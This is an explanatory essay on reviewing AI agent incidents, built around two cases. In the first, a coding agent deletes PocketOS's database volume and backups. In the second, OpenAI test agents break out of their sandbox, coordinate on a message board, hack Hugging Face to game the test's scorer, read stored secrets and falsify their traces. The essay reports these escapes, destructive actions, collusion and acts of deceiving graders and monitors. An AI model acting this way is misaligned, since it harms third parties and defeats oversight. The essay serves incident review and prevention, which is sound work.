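| The agent guessed that deleting a volume would fix a staging problem | Anthropic and Cursor, through training and instructions | No loss that day, but nothing to stop the next bad guess |
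| A token created for managing web domains could also delete storage | Railway, by narrowing the token; PocketOS, by keeping it away from the agent | Railway rejects the deletion |
| Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation | Railway | A person has a chance to refuse |
| The backups were in the volume they were meant to protect | Railway; PocketOS, by keeping a recent copy elsewhere | The database disappears, but PocketOS can restore it |

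**What was recorded?** Crane could identify the request, the token and the time the deletion took, which was enough to reconstruct the main events. The agent's written "confession", which Crane put in his headline, is weaker evidence, as is any model's account of its own reasoning. PocketOS can still compare the rules the confession lists with the agent's actual instructions.

**Who was accountable?** Crane blamed "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors", meaning Cursor and Railway. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists Crane as a deployer. Both views are reasonable, because Railway designed a token with far too much power and PocketOS let an agent work where it could find one. How the three firms divided the blame made no difference to the car rental companies that lost their bookings.

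**What had been tested?** The agent broke explicit rules against destructive actions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Two easy tests would have revealed the danger without involving an agent. An engineer could have tried to delete an empty volume with the domain token, and then tried to restore a database after losing its volume. It seems unlikely that anyone at PocketOS had run either test.

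A person would have had to step in before the deletion began, because it took only nine seconds. That could have happened if the agent had asked for help with the mismatched credential, or if Railway had held the deletion until someone approved it. Requiring a second request saying "confirm" wouldn't have been enough, because the agent could have sent that too.

Delegating less authority to the agent, in this case through a token that worked only for domains, is the control most likely to have prevented the loss. This is an inference, and the agent might have found another token. But a narrow token doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on a reviewer reading a prompt carefully. Railway's new delay is a good second barrier, much like holding each refund for an hour. A better trace would have helped explain the loss but would not have prevented it.

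The retailer should check for the same fault. If an engineer has left a database password on the server that runs the refund agent's software, the agent's three tools don't cover everything it can do.

### Agents under test at OpenAI

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents run with, so that it could see the models' full ability. The timeline below is in UTC and comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

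| When | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages |
| Late May | An internal team notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' messages, and on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After the store crashes, responders discover that agents had gained administrator access to it. They take it offline and begin to rebuild it |
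| 7 July | Cyber-security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face's live systems for the first time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the break-in affected its own data |
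| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and informs Hugging Face |

The alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came eight days and seven hours after the agents first reached Hugging Face's live systems. By then, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED, a Californian broadcaster.

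Another five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. Agents did much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems in that time, reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gaining administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

### What the records could establish

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the resulting report, draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 traces that include the agents' written reasoning.

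These records were enough to establish several basic facts. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, hoping to fool the scorer.

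The investigators also checked how complete their evidence was by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the traces for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the traces covered a bit over 90% of it. This is the coverage measure from the section on records, and it worked here because the investigators could check the messages against the traces.

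The records also had serious gaps. Some traces lost part of their contents when software reset an agent's workspace. They had start and end times but none for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened and check their method against 20 exact times. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

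More worryingly, some agents falsified their own traces. At least 96 traces, or roughly 7%, contained tool calls that appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer. Every falsified call the investigators noticed was an obvious small test, and skilful falsification would have been harder to spot. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered traces, unless the company means a different set of logs.

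For the retailer, this is the best argument for having the payment system, not the agent, record payments.

### What the investigators couldn't establish

Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or how good OpenAI's own inquiry was, because these questions were outside the terms they had agreed with OpenAI. They also couldn't question the main model or run experiments on it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, which was a sensible way to contain it.

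Nobody could read 1,300 traces in six days when many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and the error went unnoticed for some time. Others accepted the attackers' view of events too readily. The model was also one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. I trust the counts and the order of events more than the details about motive, where OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to their tasks.

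OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access American air-crash investigators get.

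### Who answered for the break-in

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepted a good deal of responsibility as a company. It called the break-in a "warning shot" that should never have happened and admitted that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to it. The leaders who handled the crash on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen agents using it in late May.

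It would probably be unfair to blame the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June. They had to improvise because they lacked clear rules on when to escalate a concern, who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it. OpenAI is only now writing clearer ones.

On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states' attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in. California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes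 after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents". Whether other labs have the same problem doesn't settle whether OpenAI took enough care. A common problem is also foreseeable, so the reply may help the state's case as much as OpenAI's.

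The two sides also describe the discovery differently. The state says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert started the investigation, and Hugging Face then helped confirm the connection. The records support OpenAI on the 19 July alert, but they also support the state's broader complaint about missed signs, since there had been warnings in May, June and early July.

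Much of the public evidence for those missed signs comes from OpenAI itself. A company that publishes a frank account gives its opponents material for a lawsuit, so companies have an incentive to disclose less. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. A legal duty to keep and hand over records would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

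### What OpenAI had tested

OpenAI had tested the closed environment, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in the package store to get out. After the rebuild, responders blocked the routes they knew about, but agents reached the internet again about a day after the tests resumed.

The test was also flawed. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. An impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to look for another way to pass. At the refund desk, a similar mistake would be to forbid the agent from leaving any request unresolved while denying it the information it needs.

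OpenAI has since run tests suggesting that its usual safeguards would have helped. The agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, and the model reviewer from Codex would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging, as is OpenAI's conclusion that its reasoning monitor would have raised the alarm in time. But they probably overstate how well the safeguards would have worked, because the company knew what it was looking for and had used that hindsight to improve its monitoring.

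### The restart on 7 July

People at OpenAI had at least three chances to prevent the break-in: in late May, on 27 June and before the restart on 7 July. The June alert is the most instructive because the monitoring worked but the test continued. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, responders found the message board and saw that agents were using the package store to reach other parts of the network.

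For this reason, human sign-off on the restart, rather than a better monitor, looks like the control most likely to have prevented the harm. The sign-off would have had to come from a named owner who had first seen the findings from May and June. This too is inference, and the owner might have trusted the repairs, as the responders did. But someone who knew that agents kept cooperating to reach the internet would have had good reason to remove the package store altogether, which OpenAI did after 19 July.

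By contrast, the traces could only have explained the break-in afterward unless someone was watching them. They contained the agents' plans during the attack, but OpenAI's reasoning monitors didn't cover these tests.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had applied on 19 July and the alert had reached someone immediately, the tests would have stopped at about 12:33, about two hours before agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

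### Reviewing an agent incident

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or checking the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A deployer can do the same on a smaller scale. The retailer can't fully review each of its 20 or so wrong decisions a day, so it might reserve full reviews for forbidden actions, losses above 1,000 euros and any error staff see five times in a week.

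1. Stop the agent and cancel its credentials, including any it may have found or created. Copy the traces, instructions, settings and version numbers to a place the agent can't reach. Keep the faulty version available for isolated tests.
2. Appoint someone to lead the review who neither owns nor built the agent. Give that person access to the records and the authority to question suppliers. Bring in an outsider if the harm reached other people.
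3. Build the timeline from systems the agent couldn't alter, such as the payment provider's statement. Start with the first warning, which may be weeks older than the first loss. Treat the agent's explanation as a lead to check.
4. Measure how long it took to get from the first harm to an alert, from the alert to someone understanding it, and from there to a stop. Each delay needs a different fix.
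5. Establish what was recorded, who answered, what had been tested and where a person could have stopped the agent. List what the evidence can't settle.
6. Take each cause in turn and ask whether the harm would still have happened without it. Label the answers as inference, and separate changes that would have prevented the harm from those that would only have explained it.
7. Repair the fault, then replay the incident along with several variations that the engineers haven't seen. Rehearse the stop procedure as well.
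8. Have the accountable owner approve the restart in writing, after reading every earlier warning. Begin with a small share of the work, and tell the people affected what happened.
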